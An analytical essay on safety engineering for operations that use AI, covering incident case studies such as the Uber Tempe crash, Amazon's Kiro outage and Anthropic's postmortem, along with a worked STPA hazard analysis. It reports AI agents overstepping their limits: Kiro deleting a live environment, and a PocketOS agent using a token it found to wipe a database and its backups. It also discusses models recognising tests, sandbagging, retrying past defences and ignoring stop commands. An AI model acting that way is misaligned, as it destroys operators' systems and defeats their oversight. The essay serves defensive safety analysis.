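People can also become less attentive because another defence has improved. In *The Missing Variable*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) examine a system for fuelling ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI component predicts whether escaping gas will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, giving operators time to act before an automatic emergency shutdown. Flehmig and colleagues warn that a very reliable AI and inattentive, poorly trained operators can together produce complacency, and that standard risk equations have no term for this.

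Suppose the AI misses ten leaks in 1,000 and the operators notice eight of those, so two go undetected. Engineers then add a device that monitors the AI and reduces its misses to four. The operators come to trust the system and notice only one of the four, so three leaks go undetected instead of two. Engineers who assumed the operators would stay as attentive as before would have predicted fewer than one.

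Flehmig and colleagues propose multiplying the usual risk by a factor between 0 and 2 that reflects how well the AI, the operators and the organisation fit together. The factor is a useful reminder that fit matters, but their case study is qualitative, and it is unclear why poor fit could at most double a risk. In the invented example, the share of misses that get past the operators rises nearly fourfold, from one in five to three in four.

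Kroll and colleagues go further than Bainbridge and call people generally ineffective as backups to automation. They also warn that a human in the loop can serve mainly to take the blame. If a medical chatbot recommends the wrong drug, the hospital may fault the nurse who failed to notice. "Generally ineffective" seems too strong, since people sometimes step in successfully, and reading a proposed repair is more engaging than watching a dial. Bainbridge suggests remedies, such as a short period of hands-on control in every shift, simulator practice, and automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. But a safety case that relies on a reviewer needs evidence of how many real errors the reviewer catches.

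### Is there such a thing as risk "from AI"?

Kroll and colleagues use problems like these to criticise much of AI safety research. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, measure a model, as do alignment tests, which check how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Kroll and colleagues consider good results necessary for responsible design but not proof of safety, because safety depends on how the model, its users and the organisation interact in a particular setting. A model that scores higher can even do more harm, for example if more accurate recognition makes abusive surveillance more effective.

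This part of the argument is sound. The hospital's new model scored better but missed more faults, and a test of the model alone cannot show how the rest of the operation will respond.

They also argue that risk arises when components interact within specific real systems. They reject framing the problem as a disaster caused by AI itself or as a risk from hypothetical future systems, and argue that talk of AI as a danger in its own right draws attention away from harm that is already happening.

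The conclusion doesn't follow from the point about components. A property of one component can raise the risk in almost every system that contains it. Methyl isocyanate is toxic whichever plant stores it, though the refrigeration and the alarm at Bhopal also affected what happened there. An engineer who knew only about the chemical could not say whether a particular plant was safe, but would have good reason to worry about every plant that stored it. The separate argument about attention may be right about which harms deserve more effort now, but it doesn't show that a model's own tendencies carry no risk.

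### A component that can work around its defences

The main reply to Kroll and colleagues is that an AI agent, unlike a valve, can pursue goals. A valve may stick, but an agent that meets an obstacle during a task may look for a way around it. People often use agents for this reason, but the obstacle could be one of the operation's defences.

Several layers of protection are much weaker against an agent that can keep retrying than against random faults. Three independent defences that each have a gap 1 per cent of the time let through only one random fault in a million. An agent that can retry each defence until it finds a gap, and keep its progress, needs about 100 tries per defence, or 300 in total. The agent needs only a tendency to keep trying until the task is complete, not human-like wishes. Whether it has that tendency, and whether it stops when someone tells it to, are properties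 of the AI component.

Barrett and colleagues show how Leveson's framework can include such facts. In their basic case, a person controls a process that includes the AI. The person's process model can be wrong in at least six ways.

| What the controller believes | What is true |
|---|---|
| Training rewarded the behaviour that people wanted | It rewarded something slightly different, and the tests did not separate the two |
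| The model pursues the goal that its developers trained it to pursue | Training produced another goal that looks the same in tests |
| Good behaviour in tests will continue in use | The model can recognise a test and behaves differently when it is unlikely to be caught |
| The tests revealed everything the model can do | It can do more, perhaps because it deliberately underperformed |
| The model is capable enough for the job | It is not |
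| Conditions still resemble those in training | They have changed, and monitoring has not detected it |

The last two beliefs could be just as wrong about a pump. Unlike a pump, however, an AI component might recognise tests and behave differently in them. Statistical estimates from tests would then be much less reliable, because they assume that a component behaves in tests as it does in use. An AI component with its own aims might also distort the information that its controllers receive, whereas the gauge at Three Mile Island misled the operators by accident.

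A command to stop may also fail for a reason that wouldn't arise with an ordinary machine. In one scenario, the AI has its own goals and obeys commands only when they don't interfere with those goals. In another, the AI understands the situation better than its controller does and ignores a command because obeying would create a hazard. Both look the same to the person at the controls, who may need time to find out which has happened and may not have it if the AI acts much faster than people can.

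The study also partly supports Kroll and colleagues. Barrett and colleagues note that safety engineers already analyse systems containing people, who can deceive, misunderstand and follow their own aims. A chief executive, for example, controls thousands of employees who together know far more than she does. Engineers therefore don't have to rebuild the framework for components with goals. But Barrett and colleagues add that AI may differ from people in its speed, how hard it pushes towards an objective and how far it can scale up deception.

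Their scenarios don't show how often such failures happen, because they worked them out by reasoning about a simple control loop and tried them on a hypothetical intelligence agency that monitors chat messages. They left out interactions among several agents and did not try to solve alignment. They consider it an open question whether the method would work for AI far more capable than people. They suggest that if a system can't be controlled effectively, the analysis might at least help designers recognise that they should not build it.

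How much a model's dispositions matter depends partly on what the operation lets it do. If the hospital's model can only mark reports, and engineers start the generator themselves every month, even a badly disposed model can do only limited damage. If the model can also edit the generator's test records, the engineers would be checking its work against records it can change. They would then need strong reasons to trust the model itself, and a high score on 500 old reports would not be enough.

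## What has gone wrong in operations that use AI?

Detailed public accounts of failures in operations that use AI are still uncommon, and most come from the companies involved. The four cases below concern a debugging service, a cloud provider, an AI laboratory and a self-driving test car. In the first case, nobody reported a wrong answer from the AI model.

### A safeguard missing in Europe

Sentry sells software that helps programmers find bugs. Its AI agent, Seer, uses a language model hosted by Google to write a summary of each new bug. On 21 February 2026, 80 to 90 per cent of requests for these summaries failed in Sentry's European Union service. Dubey's *Seer fixes Seer* gives the company's account.

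Google offers the model in several European regions, each with its own data centres. Sentry had paid for reserved capacity in one of them and was using only about 12 per cent of it, so that region should have been able to carry about eight times the load. Sentry had no guaranteed capacity in the other regions. To keep the service fast, its software stopped using a region for a while if that region produced six errors within a short time. A failed request takes two to four seconds to return an error and a debugging session can make 50 to 100 requests, so avoiding a bad region saved users a lot of waiting.

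Then Google's model became intermittently unavailable. Most requests to the reserved region still succeeded, but six errors soon accumulated and the software blocked the region. All the traffic moved to other regions, which could not handle it. They returned errors too, so the software blocked them one after another and within minutes had none left to use.

Sentry's engineers knew that the software must never block reserved capacity, and they had written an exception to prevent this in the United States. When they later bought reserved capacity in Europe, they relied on the software to use it, but nobody added the matching exception, because it belonged in a separate list that a developer had to remember to update by hand.

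A second weakness of the six-error rule was that it became stricter as traffic grew, although nobody changed it. If the software sends 100 requests in the time window, six errors are a failure rate of 6 per cent, but with 1,000 requests they are only 0.6 per cent. Dubey reports that the threshold came from the load several months earlier, and that Sentry is replacing it with one based on the error rate.

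Google's fault, the six-error rule and the missing exception were each necessary for the outage. The evidence is strongest for the missing exception, because failures returned to their usual level within minutes of Sentry adding it. This account is undisputed, but no one outside Sentry seems to have checked it. The same thing could happen to any company that buys a service from an outside supplier, whether or not the service involves AI.

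### Kiro and the engineer's permissions

In December 2025, Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers their spending, failed in part of mainland China. The Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption. Amazon blamed an employee's access permissions. The two versions below come from Landymore's *Amazon's Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*, Jacobs's *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, and a public statement by Amazon.

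| Question | The newspaper's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Kiro chose to delete the service's environment and create it again | A misconfigured role gave an engineer broader permissions than expected |
| Who approved it? | Engineers let the agent act alone, and nobody required a second person's approval | Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts |
| Did AI matter? | The outage was "entirely foreseeable" | It was a "coincidence" that AI tools were involved |
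| Was there another such outage? | Yes, an earlier one involving a different AI tool | At first, "in both instances, this was user error"; later, the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false" |

The first two rows are compatible. Amazon accepts that AI tools were involved and does not deny the deletion in its statements. If the newspaper's sources are right, Kiro's deletion of the environment and the permissions that allowed it both contributed to the outage. With narrower permissions, the agent would have had to stop or ask someone who might have refused. The permissions it had would have done no harm that day if Kiro had chosen a less drastic plan.

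Amazon correctly argues that the same problem could arise with any developer tool or with a manual change. But this shows only that outages of this kind can happen without an AI agent, and an agent could still have caused this one. House fires can also happen without a short-circuit, yet Mackie's experts could say that a short-circuit had caused the fire they investigated.

The argument is better as advice about prevention. Unlike making an agent more cautious, tightening permissions also protects a service against careless engineers. Amazon's main published remedy, mandatory peer review for access to live systems, follows this logic.

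How much the AI contributed also depends on what an engineer with the same permissions would have done. Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated the tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools that person's permissions. This assumes that an agent will use the permissions much as the person would. If agents respond to faults by deleting a running service more often than engineers, who almost never do, then permissions that were tolerable for engineers may be dangerous for agents. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To support this, it would need to publish the rates of harmful changes by agents and by engineers doing similar work.

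Amazon's two statements about the earlier outage are harder to reconcile. According to Jacobs, the company said the second incident affected no customer-facing service, so Amazon may have meant only that no AWS customer noticed it, though "entirely false" would be a strong way to say that.

Amazon reasoned similarly about several later outages on its shopping site. It said that only one involved an AI tool, and that in that case an engineer followed inaccurate advice the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still called the cause unrelated to AI, because its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have. But by its own account, the outdated wiki, the tool's advice and the engineer's trust in that advice all preceded the error.

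### Three faults behind the same complaints

In August 2025 some users of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes this to three separate faults in the systems that run the model.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests went to servers set up for very long texts | 5 August | Worse answers to 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and to 16% in the worst hour | 4 September |
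| Engineers misconfigured some servers | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| A change to the software exposed an old bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips | 25 or 26 August | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

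The first fault was small until 29 August, when engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers. The change sent many more short requests to the wrong machines, and the share of affected requests peaked two days later. The routing also tended to send a user's follow-up questions to the same server, so some people got several poor answers in a row.

The third fault affected how Claude chooses its next word, which it does by calculating a probability for each possible word and then picking at random among the likelier ones. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the most probable word was sometimes left out, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they found what they thought was the cause. Parts of the calculation used different levels of numerical precision and could rank different words first. They corrected this and removed the workaround, which now seemed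 unnecessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable words, which returned completely wrong results under certain conditions.

The engineers had assumed the workaround protected against only the problem they had just solved. The hidden bug was difficult to diagnose because it appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic has since replaced the approximate method with an exact one that is slightly less efficient.

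Anthropic tests its models with benchmarks and releases changes to small groups of users first, but these checks did not reveal the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because test scores are noisy. In a hypothetical test that draws 1,000 new questions each time, a healthy model gets 80 per cent right, and chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 percentage points. A fault that completely spoils 0.8 per cent of answers would lower the score by only 0.64 points. A fault that affects 16 per cent of answers, and cuts the success rate on those from 80 to 70 per cent, would lower it by only 1.6 points.

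Users could notice faults that such a test would miss, because they make many requests and remember odd responses. If errors are spread evenly, someone who sends 50 requests has about a one in three chance of meeting a fault that affects 0.8 per cent of requests (1 − 0.992⁵⁰). Anthropic estimates that about 30 per cent of people who used its programming tool, Claude Code, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

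The complaints were hard to interpret because the faults had different symptoms on different platforms, so together they looked like random variation. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's traffic change.

This case gives Cook's view mixed support. Each of the three faults lowered quality by itself, though together they delayed the diagnosis. In the first and third faults, a weakness did little or no visible harm until it combined with an ordinary change. The second seems to have needed only the misconfiguration.

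Anthropic suspects that the compiler bug also affected Sonnet 4 but could not reproduce it there. The company also says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, but outsiders cannot verify this from the postmortem. The technical account is detailed enough to be credible, and it includes mistakes that Anthropic had no obvious reason to invent.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious transport accidents in the United States. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from the car's records.

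| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that she will travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
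| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path. Steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second block on braking begins |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The block ends, an alarm sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 39 mph |

Each time the system reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Yet Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met such people, and the company had trained the operators for this situation with motorised dummies that stepped into the road.

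Uber had introduced the one-second block because false alarms could make the car brake violently. After that second, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to make the impact less severe. The design relied on the operator to act in an emergency, but the system did not alert her when the block began. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent about a third of the driving time looking down.

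The NTSB names the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. The other factors it lists are the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Several other changes might also have saved the pedestrian.

| Without this factor | Likely result | Basis |
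|---|---|---|
| The operator's distraction | She would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe | The NTSB's judgement, supported by tests of how far ahead a driver could see |
| Uber's decision to switch off Volvo's own emergency braking | No collision in 17 of 20 simulated versions, and an impact below 10 mph in the rest | Volvo's simulation, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly |
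| The software's treatment of pedestrians | Braking more than four seconds before impact, and no collision | Uber's simulation of a later version |

Both companies had a stake in the results of these simulations, though the Volvo result suggests that a defence already in the car could have helped. Uber had switched it off because its radar used the same frequencies as the radar in Uber's own system, and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. Uber and Volvo fixed both problems after the crash.

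Removing only the one-second block might have helped less than it seems, because the system also limited how quickly braking could build up. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43 mph, about 22 metres from the collision point. Braking immediately at the system's maximum of 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph. With the limit on build-up still in place, a rough calculation gives an impact speed above 30 mph.

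The disputed points were what the operator was looking at and how early anyone could have seen the woman. The operator told investigators that she had been looking at the car's tablet, but its records show no interaction at the time, and her streaming account was active throughout the trip. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found much better visibility than in the car's video, with a clear line of sight at 5.6 seconds before impact. The woman appears in the video only about two seconds before impact.

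It is reasonable to call the operator's conduct the "probable cause" if the term means the most direct failure, but that label is a poor guide to prevention. As Bainbridge had explained decades earlier, people's attention lapses when they monitor a machine that rarely requires intervention. Uber had also seen this problem among its own staff, when its infrequent video checks in the year before the crash caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. In autumn 2017 it nevertheless reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.

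### Did patching cause the outages of November 2026?

In the cases above, AI was part of the operation that failed. AI might also cause outages from outside an operation, by finding so many security flaws that companies have to change their software faster than they can do so safely. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports part of this explanation for the failures of November 2026. In it, Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, attributes the disruptions to companies patching vulnerabilities "on much larger scale" than before.

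According to Townhall's *Top Intel Official Reveals Real Reason Behind Recent Tech Outages* (2026), the former White House official Anne Neuberger said that organisations were using AI to find and fix security holes before attackers did, and that some of the patches were disrupting their systems. Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, expected that working through the bugs would take a couple of years.

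Making more changes, and making them in haste, could plausibly cause more outages. If one change in 10,000 causes an outage, a company that goes from 10,000 to 20,000 changes a month should expect two outages a month instead of one. If haste also makes each change 50 per cent riskier, it should expect three. But the published causes only partly fit this explanation.

| Failure | Published explanation | Was it a security patch? |
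|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A defect from July, exposed by planned maintenance, redirected traffic and peak load | No account describes the July change as one |
| Air traffic control | The installation of a network device | No, it was a hardware upgrade |
| National Security Agency's internal network | Patching of PHP, a programming language used for websites, according to Clayton | Yes, if he is right |
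| United Airlines | A technical issue that took pilots' applications offline for 30 minutes | Unknown |
| Apple | A technical issue | Unknown |

The Microsoft case fits the theory of hasty patching especially poorly, since the July change had been running for more than three months. The National Security Agency outage is the theory's best example. The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) relays reports that unnamed sources supported Clayton's account of that outage. Some also said that most of the other outages appeared to come from rapid patching with AI, but they gave no details that would explain the Microsoft or air traffic failures. It was also not known whether AI had found the PHP flaw.

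Clayton also described the cause more broadly. The Korea Times' *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (2026) reports that he spoke of outages "associated with maintenance and technical changes" at a House hearing on 18 November. Four days later he told CNN that old infrastructure needed upgrades for performance as well as security. This broader claim fits the Microsoft and air traffic control cases, but it explains less, because large companies change their systems every day and almost any outage will follow some change. To show that AI had made matters worse, someone would need to count outages before and after the rise in bug-finding and find out how many began with a security patch.

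Rediff's *Microsoft, FAA, bank outages unrelated, no hostile actor involved* (2026) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio as saying there was no reason to believe the incidents were related. This need not contradict Clayton, because outages at different companies can have separate triggers and still become more likely for a shared reason, just as a storm can make several of a hospital's defences more likely to fail. The Senate minority leader, Chuck Schumer, thought so many outages within a few days "too coincidental" to be business as usual. But part of the cluster may reflect greater news coverage, since a 30-minute fault at one airline would probably have received less attention if email and air traffic control had not just failed.

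### Repairs that make things worse

In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, predicts outages in which AI plays a more direct part. He was responding to a proposal by the engineer Boris Tane that AI agents be the first to respond when a computer service fails, and call a person only when they cannot solve the problem. Hochstein expects some teams to do this, and thinks it will often work. But the agents will need permission to change live systems without asking. He predicts that they will eventually meet a problem too complex for them and, instead of calling for help, try to repair it and make it worse. Engineers who join late will have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have done since. They may also have to work against agents that are still attempting repairs.

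Hochstein draws partly on a talk by OpenAI about security incidents in which agents pursued their goals in ways people had not expected. In 2026, AI laboratories also reported that test environments they had assumed to be isolated were not. Hochstein thinks more capable agents will be harder to predict because their behaviour will become more complex without becoming more human. This is a conjecture, and engineers could also use better models to build agents that ask for help sooner.

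A reasonable repair can easily make an overload worse. An agent that restarts a slow server moves its load onto the others, much as Microsoft's traffic software did. If those slow down too, the agent may restart them as well. Sentry's six-error rule, which used no AI, caused much the same problem by removing capacity whenever it ran short. An agent might notice the pattern and stop, but it could also try many more kinds of repair than a fixed rule can, leaving engineers with more to sort out.

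By late 2026 companies were starting to create the conditions for Hochstein's prediction. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reported in December that agents were changing how small teams find causes and speed up patching. But in many of the published examples, a person is still in charge of repairs. In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), a developer at Amazon describes an agent that diagnosed a fault in under 14 minutes at 2:30 a.m. and left the decision to an engineer. The agent only read information in 96.9 per cent of its actions through tools. At that rate, an investigation with 100 such actions would include about three that a person might need to approve, so checking them need not take much time.

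TechTarget's *Datadog shops* quotes an engineer at the games company Krafton who limits AI to assisting people, because a wrong action that is hard to undo would be too risky. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, praises Claude's ability to read logs but warns that it still confuses correlation with causation. That weakness matters more when an agent can act on its diagnosis.

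No well-documented case that clearly matches the prediction seems to have become public between August and early December 2026. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because the period is short and companies often keep such details private. Two earlier cases match part of it. One is the Cost Explorer interruption, if the newspaper's sources are right that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue alone.

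The other happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'* reports that a coding agent running on Claude had a problem with its login credentials during a routine task. It found an access token elsewhere in the system and used it to delete the company's live database and all the backups in nine seconds. The token had no restrictions, and the deletion required no confirmation. Because the same token could delete the backups, they offered no protection against its misuse. The agent later wrote that it had guessed instead of checking, but the unrestricted token is better evidence of what went wrong, since a model's explanation of its own action may be no more than a plausible story.

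In both cases a drastic repair did far more damage than the original problem. Neither account describes the long struggle that Hochstein fears, in which engineers try to work out what agents have done while the agents keep acting.

An agent was more useful in Sentry's outage. Dubey says Seer took seconds to trace about 42,000 errors to the software that blocked regions. An engineer then recognised that the reserved region should have been exempt, which required knowing what Sentry had bought. Sentry sells Seer, so it has a reason to praise the tool. Seer was also investigating a failure in its own service, and may have been able to do so only because more than 99 per cent of the errors were in the European system. If a repair agent and the product it repairs depend on the same model service, a company could lose both at once.

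## How can dangerous assumptions be found before they fail?

Even before building a system, engineers can use STPA, the hazard analysis method based on Leveson's STAMP model, to work out how an AI agent could make an outage worse. A handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018) divides the analysis into four steps. Analysts define the losses they want to prevent, model who controls what, identify commands that could do harm, and explain how each might come about.

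Suppose a company runs a website through which doctors send prescriptions to pharmacies. Its servers in the East region serve all the users, and its servers in the West region stand by with a copy of the records. An AI agent is on call day and night. When something goes wrong, it can restart servers and move traffic between regions without asking anyone, and it can call an engineer.

### Losses and hazards

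A loss, in STPA, is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. The company chooses two: patients don't get their medicines on time (L1), and prescription records are lost or wrong (L2). It then lists the hazards, describing each as a state of the whole system:

- H1: The service cannot handle the requests that reach it (L1).
- H2: The two regions hold conflicting versions of a prescription (L1 and L2).

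"A server breaks down" would not belong on this list. Leveson and Thomas warn that naming a part this early narrows the search too much, because people then overlook ways to reach the same state with nothing broken. "A flu epidemic doubles the number of prescriptions" would not belong either, because the company cannot prevent epidemics, though it can prevent a shortage of capacity.

Reversing each hazard gives a requirement. The company must keep enough working capacity for its traffic and keep the two sets of records consistent. It should also decide what happens if it fails to meet a requirement. If capacity runs out, for example, the service must turn some requests away so that the rest get through.

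### Who controls what

In the second step, analysts draw a control structure, a diagram with each controller above the things it controls. Commands go down and information comes up. The company's structure has four levels of controller:

| Controller | Commands | Information received |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Set the agent's permissions and the budget for servers | Monthly reports on outages and costs |
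| On-call engineer | Stop the agent, or take over from it | Calls from the agent, and dashboards |
| AI agent | Restart a server, or move traffic between regions | Error rates and the load on each server |
| Traffic router | Send each user to a server that responds | Whether each server answers |

The agent's call to the engineer counts as information rather than a command, because the agent has no authority over her. The diagram doesn't assume that anyone obeys a command or that a message arrives.

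Leveson and Thomas point out that drawing the structure can be enough to expose a flaw, and here it exposes two. The agent can send all the traffic to West but has no information about how much West can carry. The agent and the router also both direct traffic, but neither receives information about what the other has done. If some servers in East slow down, the router may already be steering users away from them when the agent begins restarting the other servers.

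### Four ways a command can do harm

The third step is to go through every command and ask how it could lead to a hazard. There are four standard types of unsafe control action:

| Type | Restart a server | Move traffic from East to West |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent leaves a frozen server alone while the others are close to their limit (H1) | The agent does not move traffic when East has lost power (H1) |
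| Given when harmful | The agent restarts a slow but working server when the others have no room for its users (H1) | The agent moves all the traffic when West cannot carry it (H1) |
| Wrong time or order | The agent restarts a second server before the first is back (H1) | The agent lets West accept changes to records before East has stopped accepting them (H2) |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Does not apply, because a restart is a single command | The agent stops halfway while East is still overloaded, or goes on after West is full (H1) |

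Each entry names the controller, the type, the command, the situation and the hazard. The situation matters most, because a command that was always harmful would be left out of the design. The entry has to describe the actual situation, not the controller's beliefs about it. For example, "The agent moves all the traffic because it wrongly thinks West has room" mixes the unsafe action with one of its causes, and the analyst might then stop looking for other causes.

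The same analysis applies to engineers' commands. The assumption that stopping the agent is safe fails if an engineer does it after East has stopped accepting changes and before West has started, because no doctor can then send a prescription. The company therefore needs a stop command that either completes the switch or reverses it.

Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete". This is plausible, since a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and a command it gives can only be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But the claim covers only the types, and the analyst still has to think of the situations. The handbook describes a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the motion of the ships set off the devices, and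 the ferries were stuck until tow trucks removed the cars. An analyst studying the device would have asked when disabling a car could be harmful, but might not have thought of a ferry.

### Why would the agent do that?

In the fourth step, analysts write loss scenarios, which explain how a harmful command could come about or how a harmless one could go wrong on the way. For the case in which all the traffic ends up in West and West cannot carry it, the company finds five:

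| Where the problem lies | Scenario |
|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | They tell it to move everything if East's error rate stays above 5 per cent for two minutes, whatever the state of West |
| The agent's process model | The agent relies on a note that West can carry the full load, which was true when an engineer wrote it |
| The information it receives | West's processors are almost idle, so the agent infers that there is plenty of room, but the database there allows too few connections |
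| Another controller | The engineer orders the move |
| Carrying out the command | The agent orders a move of half the traffic, gets no confirmation and repeats the order, so the router moves all of it |

The third scenario has a close parallel in the handbook's main example, a computer that brakes an airliner automatically after landing. During anti-skid braking, the measured wheel speed can briefly fall to zero. The computer could then treat the aircraft as stopped and fail to brake, even though the sensor's reading was correct.

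Barrett and colleagues wrote a table of prompts to help analysts with this step in systems that contain AI. One prompt concerns an AI component whose goals differ from those its controller assumes. In the prescription service, developers might have rewarded the agent in training for clearing alerts quickly. Moving everything to West clears the alerts in East at once, and the overload in West raises new ones only later. The prompts cover only part of this case because they leave out systems in which the AI is the controller, and here the agent controls the servers.

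The company could block all five scenarios with one change, making the router reject any move that would give West more traffic than it can carry. The router would need a correct figure for West's capacity, so the change would replace a dangerous assumption with one that is easier to check.

### A register of assumptions

Leveson proposes keeping a record of the assumptions that a system's safety relies on, and attaching a warning sign to each. She calls such a sign a leading indicator because it should appear before an accident. She adapted the idea from a planning method that the research organisation RAND developed mainly for the US Army. The prescription company's register might begin like this:

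| Assumption | What relies on it | How it could become false | Signal | Planned response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The standby region can carry the full load | The agent's permission to move all the traffic | Traffic grows, or someone removes servers to save money | The weekly peak passes 90 per cent of West's measured capacity | Add servers, and lower the router's limit if capacity has fallen |
| A restart clears the fault | The instruction to restart slow servers first | The fault is in a database that all the servers share | The same server needs a second restart within an hour | The agent stops restarting and calls an engineer |
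| Only one region accepts changes at a time | The accuracy of the records | A software update adds a route that skips the check | Both regions have changed the same record | Stop all changes and compare the records |
| An engineer can take over within ten minutes | The agent's freedom to act alone | Engineers lose practice because the agent rarely needs them | The time taken in a monthly exercise | More practice, and fewer permissions for the agent until times improve |
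| The agent acts as it did in tests | The company's approval of the agent | The supplier releases a new model | The supplier announces the release | Test the new model on past incidents before it can change anything |

Leveson calls the signal in the last row a signpost, meaning a change that the company can foresee and prepare for. The others need regular checks. She wants each entry to state how and when someone will check it, and what they will do if the assumption no longer holds.

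The first row shows how early a signal can give warning. Suppose West could carry 12,000 requests a second when engineers built it, and the evening peak was 9,000. If traffic grows by 2 per cent a month, the peak will pass 12,000 after about 15 months, even if nobody changes West. The signal at 90 per cent of capacity would appear after about nine months, leaving about five months to add servers.

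A list of assumptions is of little use unless someone is responsible for checking them. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany. According to Leveson, the designers of the air traffic system had assumed that two controllers would be on duty. They had also assumed that pilots would follow the instructions of the aircraft's collision warning device if a controller contradicted them, and that airlines would train pilots to do so. But the control centre had not had two controllers working at night for some time before the accident. The airline involved had long failed to give the training, and apparently nobody was responsible for checking that it did. Nobody had checked whether pilots were following the device's instructions either, so it is unknown whether any had disobeyed them before.

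Leveson also wants companies to decide in advance how they will respond, because people tend to explain away bad news that conflicts with their other goals. She suggests having someone outside the project do the checking. An engineer who promised to save money on servers, for example, has a reason to delay concluding that West is too small.

Her most debatable advice is to list every assumption that could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, without estimating how likely it is to fail. She argues that people often dismiss a known hazard as too unlikely, as happened at Fukushima. She accepts that judging plausibility is a rough way of judging likelihood, and would leave out a meteorite hitting an aircraft. This is a good rule for deciding what to write down, since adding an entry takes little effort, but it is less helpful for deciding what to spend money on. Two possible failures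 can be equally severe while one is a hundred times more likely, and a company that can afford to prevent only one needs at least a rough idea of which is more likely.

### Drills, injected faults, staged releases and limits

A register lists only the assumptions somebody has noticed. Testing the live service can expose others, but each kind of test has its own gaps.

In a failover drill, engineers move real traffic to the standby. This can reveal an expired password or a missing server in West that no document mentions. But companies like to hold drills when few people will notice a failure. If night traffic is 40 per cent of the peak, a night drill would succeed until the evening peak reached 30,000 requests a second. At the growth rate above, that would take about five years, so the drills would keep succeeding for nearly four years after West had become too small for the peak. The company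 could improve the test by sending the night traffic to only 40 per cent of West's servers, so that each handles as much as it would at the peak. This still wouldn't test whether a database that all the servers share could handle the peak.

Fault injection means breaking something deliberately, for example by switching off a server or slowing down a database, to see how the rest of the operation responds. It is one of the few ways to learn what the agent does in a rare emergency without waiting for one. It finds only problems connected with the faults engineers think to inject, which tend to be broken parts. STPA scenarios suggest less obvious faults, such as an outdated capacity figure or a confirmation that never arrives. The tests also carry some risk. One that Twitter ran at peak traffic set off the overload described earlier. An agent that handles one injected fault well may also do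 worse when two real faults occur together.

Staged release, in which a few machines get an update first, works well for software that runs constantly, but an on-call agent acts only when something goes wrong. If the service has four incidents a month and the new version handles one in ten, it will face its first incident after two and a half months on average. The company could instead have the new version propose a response to every incident while the old one keeps handling them. By the 3/n rule, the company would need 60 incidents, or 15 months, without a harmful proposal to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one proposal in 20 is harmful. Replaying old incidents is faster, but their records cannot show how the service would have reacted to a different repair. Staged release can also miss a fault that appears only under unusual conditions. Microsoft spread its July 2026 change over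 several weeks, and the defect still went unnoticed for months.

Limiting an agent's permissions can contain harm even when nobody has foreseen the cause. The company might let the agent restart no more than 5 per cent of the servers in any ten minutes, and move no more than a fifth of the traffic without approval. Without the ten-minute period, the agent could restart 5 per cent of the servers twenty times in a row. The servers and the router have to enforce these limits, because an agent could misread a limit that was only written in its instructions. At PocketOS, an agent got around its lack of access by using a token it had found elsewhere.

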